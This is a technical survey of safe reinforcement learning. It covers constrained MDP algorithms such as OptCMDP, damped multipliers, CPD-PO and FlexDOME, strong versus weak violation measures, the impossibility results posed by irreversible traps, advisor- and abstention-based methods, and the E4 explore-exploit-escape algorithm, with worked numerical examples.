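The search in step 3 is not a linear programme as it stands. The flow constraints multiply transition probabilities by shares of time, and now both are unknown. Efroni and colleagues replace the product with a single variable,

z_h(s, a, s′) = p_h(s′ | s, a) x_h(s, a),

which is the probability that at step h the agent is in state s, takes action a and lands in s′. If p̄ is the estimated transition probability and β the half-width of its interval, the requirement that the model lie within the interval becomes

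(p̄ − β) Σ_y z_h(s, a, y) ≤ z_h(s, a, s′) ≤ (p̄ + β) Σ_y z_h(s, a, y),

where y runs over all possible next states. This is linear in z, and so are the reward, the cost limit and the flow constraints. From the solution, the agent reads off the probability of action a in state s at step h as Σ z_h(s, a, s′) / Σ z_h(s, b, s′), where the upper sum runs over s′ and the lower one over all actions b as well.

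An optimistic planning problem has a solution whenever the true model lies within the confidence intervals, but the executed policy's true cost can exceed the planned cost by as much as the intervals allow.

The violations shrink because running setting B too often also gives the machine more data on B's cost. After 25 trials of B, the lowest plausible cost is 0.8 and the true cost of the policy is 3.75. If the excess in episode k is about 1/√k, the total over K episodes is about 2√K, which is 200 after 10,000 episodes and 2,000 after a million. Efroni and colleagues prove bounds of this form for OptCMDP. With high probability, the regret and the violation, each counted only over the bad episodes, grow at most like H²√K, up to logarithmic factors, a factor for the size of the problem, and a term that does not depend on K.

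The linear programme takes a lot of computation because it has on the order of S²AH variables. With 100 states, 10 actions and 20 steps, that is two million variables in every episode. A second version, OptCMDP-bonus, has only about SAH, or 20,000. It plans with the average transition probabilities. To allow for errors in these averages, it lowers each cost further, by H times the sum of the half-widths for the transitions. The factor is H because landing in the wrong state can change the cost of all the remaining steps. The bound keeps the same √K term but has a much larger constant term, partly because these deductions can push the estimated total cost far below zero.

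An algorithm can be optimistic about reward without being optimistic about cost. Zheng and Ratliff's algorithm uses the upper end of each cost interval and satisfies the constraint throughout learning with high probability, but it must be given the transition probabilities and a safe baseline policy in advance.

### A price that rises only after overspending

The third cause remains even when the agent knows the model exactly. Suppose the machine's operator knows every reward and cost but finds the policy by adjusting the multiplier λ after each episode, with λ ← max(0, λ + 0.03 (C − 3)). λ starts at zero, so wear carries no penalty and the machine always runs fast. Each fast episode has a cost of 10 and raises λ by 0.21. After four of them, λ is 0.84, above the critical value of 0.8, and the machine switches to always running slow. Each slow episode lowers λ by 0.09, so after one, λ is 0.75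 and the machine runs fast again. From then on, every ten episodes consist of three fast ones and seven slow ones.

A smaller step size changes λ more slowly, but the machine still alternates between always fast and always slow, and three episodes in ten exceed the budget by 7.

Efroni and colleagues analyse two algorithms of this kind for unknown environments. OptDual-CMDP finds the best policy for the current λ in an optimistic model, as the machine does here with the true model, and then updates λ. OptPrimalDual-CMDP needs less computation because it only evaluates the current policy and shifts its action probabilities a little towards the actions that look better at the current λ. The policy then changes gradually, but it can still overshoot. λ keeps rising while the cost is above the budget, so it peaks just as the cost falls back to the budget. The high λ is still pushing the policy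 towards caution at that point, so the cost continues to fall. The reverse happens when the cost rises back to the budget from below.

### How a signed total hides the swings

In each cycle of ten episodes, the machine runs three fast episodes that each exceed the budget by 7 and seven slow ones that each stay 3 below it, so the signed total is zero. Compared with the best feasible policy, the slow episodes earn 7 × 2.4 = 16.8 less in total and the fast ones earn 3 × 5.6 = 16.8 more, so the reward differences also cancel and the machine performs perfectly by both measures.

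The literature calls the signed total weak violation and the sum of the excesses strong violation:

weak violation = Σₖ (C(πₖ) − d)  and  strong violation = Σₖ max(0, C(πₖ) − d),

where πₖ is the policy in episode k. Strong regret likewise counts only the episodes that earn less than the best feasible policy. With a budget of 0.5 and episode costs that alternate between 0.2 and 0.8, 1,000 episodes give a weak violation of zero and a strong violation of 150.

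Efroni and colleagues could bound only the weak measures for their multiplier algorithms, and they suspect that this limitation comes from the method rather than their proof. The machine's strong violation grows by 21 every ten episodes, which supports their suspicion.

The signed total suits a cap on a company's yearly emissions, but some harms cannot be offset. Stradi, Marchesi and colleagues (2024), in *Optimal Strong Regret and Violation in Constrained MDPs via Policy Optimization*, give the example of a self-driving car, which cannot make up for past crashes by driving too cautiously later.

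Strong violation still averages over the possible outcomes of each episode and over the steps within it. *Instance-Dependent Regret for CMDPs with Step-Wise Constraints* (Zuo, Stradi and colleagues, 2026) limits the mean cost of each step and adds up the excesses along the path the agent actually takes. Its algorithm needs no known safe policy and keeps this total within the order of √K. If every mean cost above the limit exceeds it by at least a fixed gap, the total grows only like a power of log K.

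### Damping the swings

Müller, Alatur and colleagues (2024), in *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs*, gave the first efficient multiplier algorithm with a proof that strong regret and strong violation both grow more slowly than the number of episodes. They add two terms to the Lagrangian:

L_τ(π, λ) = L(π, λ) + τ (entropy of π + λ²/2),

where τ is a small positive number. The entropy term rewards randomness in the policy, so a small change in price no longer makes the policy jump from one extreme to the other. The λ² term pulls the price back towards zero, and the update becomes λ ← (1 − ητ) λ + η (C − d), kept between zero and an upper limit.

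In the machine example, no multiplier λ made running fast 30% of the time the only best policy under the original Lagrangian. With τ = 0.1, the entropy term makes it the only best policy when λ is about 0.885. The λ² term adds a small error, because the solution has a cost of d + τλ, about 3.09 for the machine, instead of d. The algorithm therefore has to use a smaller τ when it plans for more episodes, but a smaller τ damps the swings less.

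This compromise makes the proven rate slow. Müller and colleagues bound both strong measures by a constant times K^0.93, so the bound on the average violation per episode falls like K^−0.07. Halving that bound takes more than 16,000 times as many episodes, compared with four times as many under a √K bound.

A bound on strong violation limits the number of bad episodes. If the total excess is at most B, no more than B/ε episodes can exceed the budget by ε or more. Since B grows more slowly than the number of episodes K, the share of such episodes tends to zero. Under a bound on weak violation, half of all episodes could still be unsafe.

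Müller and colleagues also tested the algorithm on a random CMDP with five states, five actions and five steps per episode. Random rewards and constraints rarely conflict, so the researchers generated the constraint signal as one minus the reward, plus noise. The two original multiplier algorithms kept violating the constraint throughout the simulation, while the swings of the damped versions died down. Changing the step size changed the speed of the original algorithms' swings but not their size. By the weak measures, the original algorithms did better than the damped ones.

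The experiment shows that the swings do occur, but it is a small test with a single constraint. The damped algorithm also used hand-tuned settings, because with the settings from the proof, its advantage appears only after a very large number of episodes.

### Better bounds, and what they still allow

Stradi and colleagues reach √K for both strong measures with an efficient algorithm, CPD-PO. Its multiplier is zero if the optimistic estimate of the current policy's cost is within the budget, and (H + 1)/ζ otherwise, where ζ is the largest slack of any policy. The larger value is high enough that no policy can gain by exceeding the budget. For the machine, any multiplier of at least 0.8 is high enough. The multiplier depends on the current policy instead of building up over past episodes, so it drops to zero as soon as the estimated cost is back within the budget. CPD-PO updates the policy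 with a method designed for rewards that change arbitrarily between episodes, so it can handle these jumps in the multiplier. The algorithm needs ζ as an input, but not a policy that achieves it.

Zuo, Wang and He (2026), in *Near-Constant Strong Violation and Last-Iterate Convergence for Online CMDPs*, combine damping with a safety margin. Their algorithm, FlexDOME, aims for a cost of d − εₜ in episode t, where the margin εₜ shrinks as the estimates improve. Earlier methods chose margins whose sum offset the sum of the errors, which is enough to control weak violation. Under strong violation, a large margin later cannot offset an early excess, so the margin must shrink no faster than the error.

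| Algorithm | Method | Strong regret | Strong violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| OptCMDP (Efroni and colleagues) | Linear programme | √K | √K |
| Damped multiplier (Müller and colleagues) | Entropy and λ² terms | K^0.93 | K^0.93 |
| CPD-PO (Stradi and colleagues) | Two-valued multiplier | √K | √K |
| FlexDOME (Zuo and colleagues) | Damping and a shrinking margin | K^(5/6) | Constant |

The table omits logarithmic factors and the size of the problem. Compared with CPD-PO, FlexDOME trades more regret for less violation. Stradi and colleagues' regret bound is optimal, but their paper's title also calls the violation bound optimal, and FlexDOME shows that violation can grow more slowly than √K.

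A constant bound on violation can still be large. *Toward Optimal Regret in Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints* (Zuo and Stradi, 2026) describes CV-OPS, a 2025 algorithm by Stradi and co-authors that starts without a known safe policy and exceeds the budget while searching for one. Its strong violation is of order 1/ζ⁴ however long it runs, where ζ is the slack. With a slack of 0.1, 1/ζ⁴ is 10,000, before the other factors.

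The guarantees also depend on the costs following a fixed distribution. *Beyond Slater's Condition in Online CMDPs with Stochastic and Adversarial Constraints* (2025) bounds strong violation in that case, but only weak violation when an adversary can change the costs from one episode to the next.

A total gives little information about any particular policy, including the last one. According to *Last-Iterate Guarantees for Online Reinforcement Learning in Structured Constrained MDPs* (2026), most results for multiplier methods cover averages or mixtures of policies instead of the final policy. But Müller et al. and Zuo et al. both prove that the latest policy approaches the optimum.

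Even a √K bound on strong violation allows the agent to exceed the budget in every episode, as long as the excess shrinks like 1/√k. It also allows a few severe violations. A total violation of 2,000 over a million episodes could mean an average excess of 0.002 per episode, or about 286 episodes in which the machine always runs fast. Even one such episode may be unacceptable if the harm is permanent.

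Müller and colleagues attribute the remaining violations to the problem itself. Without other prior knowledge, an agent that knows neither the costs nor the transition probabilities cannot tell that an action is unsafe before trying it at least once.

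## What must an agent know in advance when mistakes cannot be undone?

A bound on total violation tolerates some mistakes because every episode starts afresh, but a robot that drives off a ledge cannot start another episode. A trap is a state, or set of states, from which no policy can recover. An agent that may meet traps cannot learn safely without prior knowledge, and the methods below differ mainly in what the agent starts with.

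### Two environments that no safe test can tell apart

*Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) gives a minimal example. An agent has two actions, a and b, and does not know which of two environments it is in. In one, a earns a reward of 1 at every step, while b leads to a state where every later reward is 0, whatever the agent does. In the other, the effects of a and b are swapped.

If the agent takes action *a* first with probability q, it falls into the trap with probability 1 − q in one environment and q in the other. These probabilities add up to 1, so in at least one environment the risk is 50% or more. Over T steps, its expected loss there is at least about T/2, and nothing the agent learns later can reduce it. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues call this the "Heaven or Hell" problem in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025).

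Adding a harmless third action does not solve the problem. Suppose waiting earns 0.5 and changes nothing. An agent that always waits stays safe, but waiting looks the same in both environments, so the agent never learns which of the other actions is good and earns 0.5 less at every step than it would by taking that action.

The argument rests on four premises:

- Both environments produce the same observations until the agent tries a or b. A sensor that shows the trap from a distance would break this premise, and so would an advisor who knows the way.
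- The harm is permanent. If someone resets the agent, one bad episode teaches it which action to avoid.
- The guarantee must hold in both environments. An agent with good reason to think one of them very unlikely can settle for a small risk.
- A single try can do more harm than the budget allows. If falling into the trap had a cost of 100 and the budget were 3, an agent that otherwise waits at no cost could try one of the actions with a probability of 3%.

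Liaw and Plaut (2026) note in *Learning When Not to Learn* that methods with zero violation generally rely on the last of these escapes, because they assume that the violation at each step has an upper limit and that the agent knows a baseline policy with slack. When the budget is zero, no policy can have slack.

### Resets and reachability

Most learning theory assumes that harm can be undone. OptCMDP, for example, resets the agent after each episode. This is realistic in a simulator, or in a laboratory where a technician can stand a fallen robot up again.

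The other common approach is to assume that the agent can reach every state from every other state by following some policy. Researchers call such an environment communicating or, more loosely, ergodic. The E4 algorithm, which plans its own way back from unknown states, makes an assumption of this kind about the environment's diameter.

A less obvious way is to change the definition of regret. Some papers compare the agent with the best policy from its current state rather than its starting state. Under that definition, an agent that has fallen into the trap has no further regret, because every policy earns 0 from there. Kosoy adds that algorithms with a random exploration phase end up entering every trap they encounter.

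### Agents that try everything

Even this lenient standard is dangerous to meet. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) studies an agent that acts in one unbroken run. Its environment may depend on the whole history, provided a program can compute the probabilities, and rewards lie between 0 and 1. The agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if, in every such environment, its expected discounted reward approaches the best achievable from its current position, with probability 1.

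The theorem also requires that no course of action in the true environment brings near-maximal reward for ever, a condition called No Heaven. Under these conditions, for any event, the agent will with probability 1 either make it happen or reach a point where it is no longer accessible. An event remains accessible if some recognisable situation keeps recurring in which a fixed plan of k steps would cause the event with at least some probability ε. If the event is the agent's destruction, the agent will either be destroyed or lose the ability to destroy itself, a loss that Cohen and colleagues call incapacitation.

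The proof builds a twin environment, much like Kosoy's example. Suppose a robot tries a dangerous jump n times and then gives it up for good. Some computable environment behaves exactly like the real one until the robot jumps again, then gives the maximal reward for ever. The robot sees the same things in both environments, so it gives up jumping in the twin too, stays short of the optimum for ever, and is therefore not asymptotically optimal. An asymptotically optimal agent must repeat every computable plan infinitely often in every recognisable situation that keeps recurring. If each jump has a 1% chance of destroying the robot, its chance of surviving 500 jumps is 0.7%, and its chance of surviving infinitely many is zero.

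Cohen and colleagues prove a similar result for agents that approach the optimum only on average over time. For these agents, destruction may remain accessible, but only in situations that do not continue to take up a fixed share of the agent's time.

The theorem does not specify when the agent will be destroyed, and "incapacitated" covers a wide range of outcomes. It includes an agent locked in a padded room and, as Cohen and colleagues concede, a chess program that never had any means of destroying itself. The result depends on the agent being asymptotically optimal in every computable environment. Cohen and colleagues are too broad in claiming that their results apply to any agent that cannot rule out a computable environment in advance. AIXI, an idealised agent that maximises expected reward under a prior over all computable environments, rules none of them out, but it is not asymptotically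 optimal because it may decide that further exploration is not worthwhile.

They illustrate this with a simplified agent. One action always pays 0.5. The other pays 0 until some unknown time and 1 from then on, but the agent's prior gives a 50% chance that it never starts paying. With a discount factor of 0.9, trying the second action once at the start raises the normalised expected value from 0.5 to at least 0.5875, so the agent explores. If a try at step 100 still pays 0, the probability that the action will never pay rises to 102/103, and one more try would lower the value to at most 0.455. The agent therefore stops trying and won't find out if the second action later starts to pay.

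### Returnability as a definition of safety

An agent with a prior belief can also use it to avoid places it could not leave. Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, define safety as a high enough probability of getting back. The agent starts from a home state s₀ with a belief, a probability distribution over possible environments. It follows an outbound policy until a recall at a random time T, with a chance of 1 − γ at each step. The outbound policy is δ-safe if there is a return policy π_r for which

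E[ Pr(the agent reaches s₀ from s_T under π_r) ] ≥ δ,

where the average runs over the belief, the recall time and the outbound path.

Three counterexamples explain why they chose this definition:

- A list of safe actions is not enough. In one small environment, alternating between actions a and b is safe at the 0.8 level, while taking a once and then c repeatedly ends in a trap for certain. Both policies begin with the same action in the same state.
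- A way home must exist that the agent can actually follow. If the way back runs through one door in half of the possible environments and another door in the rest, a return route always exists, but the agent does not know which one to take.
- The average environment can be misleading. Suppose a robot is 90% sure that a door always opens and otherwise expects it never to open. In the average environment, the door opens on 90% of attempts, so a robot that keeps trying is sure to get through. Its real chance is 90%.

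Later papers use stricter versions of returnability. *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2016) assumes deterministic moves and works backwards from the states already known to be safe, adding any state from which a single move leads into the set. *Provably Safe PAC-MDP Exploration Using Analogies* (Roderick, Nagarajan and Kolter, 2021) requires that the agent can return with probability 1 without taking a dangerous action. This excludes "safe islands", regions that are harmless in themselves but have no safe exit.

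Checking Moldovan and Abbeel's condition exactly is NP-hard. They prove this by turning a logical formula into a map where the values of its variables determine which passages are open. The agent's belief gives every combination of values the same probability, and the way back is open only for combinations that make the formula true. Deciding whether the agent has any chance of returning is therefore as hard as deciding whether the formula can be satisfied.

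Their practical method uses the average environment but subtracts a penalty wherever the agent is unsure what an action does. If a move either always works or never works, and the agent believes it works with probability q, the penalty per attempt is 2q(1 − q). For the door, q is 0.9, so the penalty is 0.18. If v is the value of trying until the door opens, then v = 0.9 − 0.18 + 0.1v, which gives v = 0.8. The true probability is 0.9, so the method is cautious and estimates the risk of failure at twice its true value.

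With u(s, a) for the penalty, the agent plans in two stages:

1. It solves an ordinary Markov decision process for the best return policy. This gives a lower bound v(s) on the chance of getting home from each state s.
2. It solves a CMDP for the best outbound policy, with a bonus for visiting places it knows little about, under the constraint E[ Σₜ γᵗ ((1 − γ) v(sₜ) − γ u(sₜ, aₜ)) ] ≥ δ.

The constraint limits an expected discounted total, so the standard linear programme can solve the second stage. The agent replans after every step.

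### Exploring grids and Martian terrain

Moldovan and Abbeel first tested the method on grids whose squares have random heights from 1 to 5. The agent can drop down any distance but can climb only one level at a time, so a deep pit is a trap. On entering a square, it sees the heights of the squares around it. In one example, moving east cuts off the way back at only one of the five possible heights of an unseen square, so the risk is 20%. The method overestimates it as 40%, and at δ = 1 the agent does not make the move. On randomly generated grids, the safe explorer uncovered more squares than ordinary explorers, which got stuck early.

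The second test simulated a rover on a real 2 km by 1 km area of Mars for 15,000 steps. The rover started with a rough height map from orbit and could measure nearby heights more accurately. It could descend slopes of up to 45 degrees but climb slopes of only up to 5 degrees. The table shows how far each run reduced the height map's entropy, a measure of its uncertainty, and the average planning time per step.

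| Required chance of return (δ) | Entropy reduction | Planning time per step |
|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 7,680 | 5.9 s |
| 0.90 | 12,660 | 10.9 s |
| 0.70 | 35,975 | 4.6 s |
| None | 3,214 | 1.6 s |

The unconstrained rover learned least because it soon got stuck in a crater. A rover that had to meet the 0.98 level only in the average environment did just as badly, which supports using a penalty.

In these results, the 0.98 limit applies to each new plan separately, so a rover's chance of avoiding every trap over the whole run can be lower than 98%. A rover that has taken a 2% risk without getting trapped may take another. After ten such risks, the chance that it can still return is about 82%.

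The method also depends on learning about places before visiting them. The rover can do this because it sees heights from a distance and knows how height differences determine which moves will work. Roderick and colleagues consider knowing this relationship a strong assumption. If the danger were soft sand that looked like firm ground, neither the sensor nor the planner would help.

### An advisor who avoids traps

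Much of what people know about danger is hard to write down as a probability distribution. Kosoy instead lets the agent have an advisor act in its place for a step while it watches. In every state, the advisor must avoid any action that destroys long-term value. Most of its other actions may be poor, but it must take a long-run optimal action with a probability above ε.

The agent can solve the two-environment problem by asking an advisor for help once. An advisor who avoids traps takes action a in one environment and action b in the other, so the agent knows after one step which environment it is in.

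The general algorithm starts with N hypotheses, each combining a model of the environment with a model of the advisor. It picks a hypothesis at random, weighted by current probability, and follows the best policy for that hypothesis for a while. Before each action, it checks whether the advisor might take the same action under every remaining hypothesis. If not, it delegates the step to the advisor. It drops hypotheses once their probability falls below a threshold.

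For a discount factor γ, the total regret is at most of order (1 − γ)^(−3/4), and the number of delegations is of order (1 − γ)^(−1/4). With γ = 0.9999, the agent looks about 10,000 steps ahead, and these expressions equal 1,000 and 10. This regret counts the full loss from falling into a trap, unlike the lenient definition.

However, both bounds contain large factors, including N^1.5 for N hypotheses. With 100 hypotheses, that factor is 1,000, and even ignoring the other factors, the regret bound is useful only if the agent looks at least a trillion steps ahead. The proof also requires that the numbers of states and actions be finite and that one of the hypotheses be true.

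Cohen and colleagues do not assume a finite state space. Their agent, Mentee, holds a belief over all computable environments and over possible mentor policies. It hands control to the mentor with a probability that rises with the information it expects to gain. Because it starts with finite uncertainty, this probability tends to zero, and its expected reward eventually at least matches the mentor's. The theorem gives no convergence rate, and the ideal agent is not computable in practice. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that only Mentee's exploration is safe. When it acts on its own, it can still enter a trap that it has misjudged.

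They tested an approximation of Mentee on a 10 × 10 grid in which each cell had a 20% chance of holding a trap that gives a reward of −30 forever. The mentor knew where the traps were but otherwise moved at random. Over 20 runs, Mentee earned more on average than its mentor and three asymptotically optimal agents, and it handed control to the mentor on 6.7% of steps.

### Asking for help only in unfamiliar situations

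Agents in the real world rarely see the same state twice, so they need a rule for applying advice from one state in another. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, use a rule they call local generalisation. Under this rule, if an agent in state s takes the action the mentor would take in a nearby state s′, it is nearly as safe as if it took the mentor's action for s. The two chances of avoiding a catastrophe differ by at most a constant L times the distance between the states.

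The agent tries to maximise the product of these chances over all T steps, which is its overall chance of avoiding catastrophe. A high product is much harder to achieve than a high average. An agent that is 99.9% safe at each of 1,000 steps has only a 37% chance of getting through them all.

Besides local generalisation, the agent needs to know that the mentor's policy belongs to a learnable class. Plaut and colleagues prove that if the mentor's policy can be any policy that satisfies local generalisation, an agent that asks for help on a vanishing share of steps is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe in the worst case, even when the mentor is perfectly safe. One kind of learnable class has finite Littlestone dimension d, which means that a learner told the right answer after every guess can keep its mistakes to at most d, whatever order the questions come in.

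The 2025 paper by Plaut and colleagues gives an algorithm with explicit rates. At each step, an ordinary learning algorithm guesses what the mentor would do. The agent follows the guess only if the mentor has already chosen the same action in a state within distance ε. Otherwise it asks. A wrong guess can then add at most Lε to the risk, so the total extra risk is at most Lε times the number of wrong guesses. With n dimensions to describe the state and a suitable ε, the bounds are as follows, leaving out constants and logarithms:

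- The extra risk over the whole run, compared with the mentor, shrinks like T^(−1/(2n+2)).
- The number of questions grows like T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)).

Over a million steps, this comes to about 32,000 questions with one dimension, or 3% of the steps. With ten dimensions, it is more than half of the steps, and halving that share would require a run about four million times as long.

The same paper extends the result from avoiding catastrophe to earning reward in environments with traps, no resets and infinitely many states. Both regret and the number of questions grow more slowly than T. Regret is the gap between the agent's total reward and the mentor's when both start in the same state, so it includes the reward lost to any trap that only the agent enters.

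Kosoy's agent can approach the optimum with a mediocre advisor, but Plaut and colleagues guarantee only that their agent will come close to the mentor's performance. A mentor who enters traps therefore gives their agent no protection. The agent also needs a measure of distance that reflects danger. In their example, a 3 mm spot and a 3.1 mm spot on an X-ray usually carry a similar risk of cancer. If the risk jumped at 3 mm, a measure based on size alone would treat two very different cases as alike.

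### Abstaining when nobody can help

Liaw and Plaut replace the mentor with the option of doing nothing. At each step, the agent sees a situation described by n numbers and chooses between abstaining and running an existing policy. Abstaining always earns 0, while running the policy earns at most 1 but can lose any amount. The agent knows that the policy works in one familiar situation, the origin, and that the policy's reward changes by at most L per unit of distance between situations. The situations are drawn independently from a fixed distribution.

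Abstaining gives no information about what the policy would have earned, so the impossibility argument can apply again. If every situation is at distance T from the origin, the policy might earn 1 everywhere, or it might lose about LT in a single try. No algorithm can have regret that grows more slowly than T in both cases.

The algorithm therefore abstains whenever the situation is further than ln T from the origin. It divides the area within that radius into small cubes and runs the policy in each cube until the data show that the policy's average reward there is negative. This makes the algorithm optimistic within the radius, even though a single mistake there can reduce the reward by roughly L ln T.

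The regret is at most of order

(L + σ²) T^((n+1)/(n+2)) (ln T)^(n+1) + T · Pr(distance ≥ ln T),

where σ measures the noise in the rewards. The second term is the price of abstaining in unfamiliar situations. For any fixed distribution, both terms grow more slowly than T, but the bound is weak for runs of moderate length. An agent that always abstains has a regret of at most T. Even with one dimension, L + σ² = 1 and no second term, the bound falls below T only after about 25 million steps, if the hidden constant is 1.

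Liaw and Plaut also acknowledge that no error in their model is fully permanent. A large loss ruins a run of a given length, but a long enough run can absorb it, so their result does not cover traps.

### What each kind of prior knowledge rules out

All of these methods rule out some pair of environments that the agent could not safely tell apart. They differ in what they rule out, and a designer has to judge whether those possibilities can also be ruled out in the real environment.

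| Prior knowledge | What it rules out | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The agent returns to a starting state after each episode | Harm that outlasts an episode | OptCMDP |
| Every state is reachable from every other | Traps | E4 |
| A baseline policy with known slack, and a limit on harm per step | Having no safe way to begin, and ruin from a single try | Methods with zero violation |
| A safe starting set and a measure of similarity between actions | Dangers unlike anything the agent can test safely | Roderick and colleagues |
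| A belief over environments, with advance observation | Environments outside the belief, and dangers visible only on arrival | Moldovan and Abbeel |
| An advisor who never enters traps | Fatal mistakes by the advisor | Kosoy |
| A mentor with a learnable policy, and a distance that reflects danger | Sudden changes in risk between similar states | Plaut and colleagues |
| A safe option to abstain, and a policy that works in familiar situations | Situations in which doing nothing is itself harmful | Liaw and Plaut |

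## How does E4 separate exploiting, exploring and returning to known states?

E4 (Explicit Explore, Exploit, or Escape) is a learning algorithm for an agent that acts in one unbroken run and must stay within a cost budget throughout. It assumes that the environment has no traps, so there is always some way back from an unfamiliar place. But the way back may have a high cost, and an agent that has used up its budget can't take it without exceeding the limit. E4 therefore plans the return separately and lets the agent explore only while enough of the budget is left to get back.

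E4 (*Explicit Explore, Exploit, or Escape*; Bossens and Bishop, 2022) extends E3 (Explicit Explore or Exploit), an older algorithm that has no budget, and keeps much of E3's structure.

### Known states and balanced wandering in E3

In *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time*, Kearns and Singh (2002) developed E3 for ordinary Markov decision processes. They proved that an agent can find a near-optimal policy in a number of steps that grows only polynomially with the number of states and with how far ahead the agent has to plan.

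The agent builds a model of its environment from experience, but it plans only with the parts of the model that are accurate. A state is known once the agent has tried every action there often enough. All other states are unknown, whether the agent has visited them a few times or never seen them.

In an unknown state, the agent takes the action it has tried least often there, which Kearns and Singh call balanced wandering. This spreads the trials evenly, so all the actions reach the required number of trials at about the same time. It also limits how long the wandering can last. If there are N states and each needs m visits to become known, the first becomes known within N(m − 1) + 1 steps of wandering and the last within Nm. With 100 states and 50 visits each, those limits are 4,901 and 5,000 steps. The steps need not be consecutive, because the agent does other things in between.

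### The choice between exploring and exploiting

When the agent reaches a known state, it stops wandering and plans the next T steps. Its model covers only the known states, so Kearns and Singh add one artificial end state to represent all the others. Any move out of the known states leads there, and the agent earns nothing more. Since rewards are never negative, a policy earns at least as much in the real environment as in an exact version of this model.

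The agent then solves two planning problems:

- In the first, it earns the usual rewards. The solution is the exploitation policy.
- In the second, it earns a reward only for reaching the end state. The solution is the exploration policy.

Kearns and Singh's explore-or-exploit lemma guarantees that either some policy earns nearly the optimal reward without leaving the known states, or some policy has a reasonable chance of reaching an unknown state within T steps. If the exploitation policy is good enough, the agent uses it. Otherwise it explores, and each time it reaches an unknown state, it takes at least one more step of wandering. The agent may find a near-optimal policy long before it has a model of the whole environment.

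Optimistic algorithms such as OptCMDP combine exploring and exploiting in a single plan. But an E3 agent detects when it is about to leave the known states, so a designer can set different limits for before and after it leaves.

### Why E3 cannot keep within a budget

E3 has no cost signal. Adding one to both planning problems would not be enough, because the model covers only the known states and omits any costs the agent incurs outside them. An exploration policy could therefore have a low estimated cost because all of its harm occurs outside the known states.

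Balanced wandering makes this worse, because the agent tries harmful actions as often as harmless ones. If every action needs 50 trials and one action has a cost of 10 per trial, the agent incurs a cost of 500 from that action in each state where it is available. The agent also has no plan for returning to a known state. It wanders until it happens to reach one, and at the start of learning none exist.

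Kearns and Singh's guarantee for discounted rewards is a PAC guarantee, so it covers only the policy that the agent returns when it stops. They acknowledge that under discounting an agent cannot recover from "youthful mistakes", and these mistakes are the main problem for a learner with a cost limit.

### Three planning problems in E4

An E4 agent begins with at least one known state, so it has somewhere to return to. It also knows upper limits on the reward and cost of a single step, r_max and c_max. It works with three induced CMDPs, each of which covers only some of the states and ends when the agent leaves them. In the table, d_K is the part of the budget for the known states, d_U is the part for a visit to unknown states, and ε is the allowed error.

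| Problem | States covered | Reward | Cost per step | Cost limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploitation | Known | The estimated reward, and 0 after leaving | Estimated | d_K − 2ε |
| Exploration | Known | r_max for reaching an unknown state, otherwise 0 | Estimated | d_K − 2ε |
| Escape | Unknown | The usual reward, and 0 for reaching a known state | c_max | d_U |

The 2ε margin in the first two rows covers two errors. The estimated model may underestimate the cost by up to ε. The planner also covers only T steps, which omits up to ε of later cost. A policy whose planned cost is at most d_K − 2ε therefore has, with high probability, a true expected cost of at most d_K among the known states.

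The escape problem is much more pessimistic, because it assumes that every step in an unknown state has the maximum cost and that the transitions are the worst in the uncertainty set. Suppose a robot in an unfamiliar storeroom can leave by a detour that always takes two steps, or through a door that opens on each attempt with a probability between 0.2 and 0.9. In the worst case, the probability is 0.2 and the door takes five attempts on average, so the robot should plan to use the detour. At the midpoint of 0.55, the door would take only 1.8 attempts on average and look faster. The uncertainty set must exclude models with no way back, which requires prior knowledge about states that the agent has never visited.

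Bossens and Bishop intend the escape policy to return to known states as quickly as possible, but their formal definition does not quite achieve this. It keeps the ordinary rewards of the unknown states and gives no reward for returning, so the best policy could stay in unknown states collecting reward until it had used up the budget d_U. Minimising the worst-case cost instead would give the intended behaviour, because each step outside the known states has the same cost before discounting.

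### The explore-or-exploit lemma with a budget

The lemma from E3 needs only a small change to include a budget. Let π* be the policy with the highest expected reward over the next T steps among those with an expected cost of at most d, and let V* be its reward. Let G = r_max/(1 − γ), which is the most that any run can earn. For any ε, at least one of these statements is true:

- Some policy earns at least V* − ε in the known-state CMDP and has a cost there of at most d.
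- Some policy reaches an unknown state within T steps with a probability greater than ε/G, and has a cost in the known-state CMDP of at most d.

The proof looks at what happens when the agent follows π*:

1. The known-state CMDP is the same as the real environment except that runs end when the agent leaves the known states. Costs are never negative, so ending a run early cannot make it more expensive. π* is therefore within the budget in the known-state CMDP too.
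2. If π* earns at least V* − ε there, the first statement is true.
3. Otherwise, split V* into the reward from runs that stay in known states for all T steps and the reward from runs that leave. The runs that stay are the same in both environments, so they contribute less than V* − ε. The runs that leave must contribute more than ε.
4. No run earns more than G, so the runs that leave must have a total probability greater than ε/G. The second statement is then true.

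With γ = 0.98 and r_max = 1, G is 50. If V* is 20 but π* has a value of 15 in the known-state CMDP, the runs that leave the known states contribute at least 5, so they make up at least 5/50, or 10%, of all runs. With ε = 1, the lemma guarantees a chance of more than 2%, so the agent may need up to 50 attempts on average to reach an unknown state.

The agent cannot directly check whether its exploitation policy is good enough, because it does not know V*. Bossens and Bishop suggest that it explore first, for as long as the chance of reaching an unknown state is likely to be above ε/G. Once that chance is almost certainly below ε/G, the second statement is false, so a good exploitation policy must exist.

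The cost limit in the second statement covers only the trip to the first unknown state. The rest of E4 deals with the cost after that.

### One full cycle

A complete exploration cycle has six steps:

1. **Plan.** From a known state, the agent computes an exploitation policy and an exploration policy.
2. **Explore.** If it decides to explore, it follows the exploration policy for up to T steps. If it does not reach an unknown state, it goes straight to step 6.
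3. **Set the escape budget.** On entering an unknown state, the agent works out how much it can spend there, given what it has just spent in the known states. It then computes an escape policy for the worst case.
4. **Wander.** It takes the least-tried action in each state and records the results. After every step, it checks whether it can still afford another step and the way back.
5. **Escape.** When the check fails, it follows the escape policy until it reaches a known state.
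6. **Return to safety.** It follows a low-cost safe return policy for T steps within the known states, and then starts again.

The escape policy tends to repeat the same few actions, so it does little to make states known. Most of the useful data come from step 4, and a larger escape budget makes that step longer.

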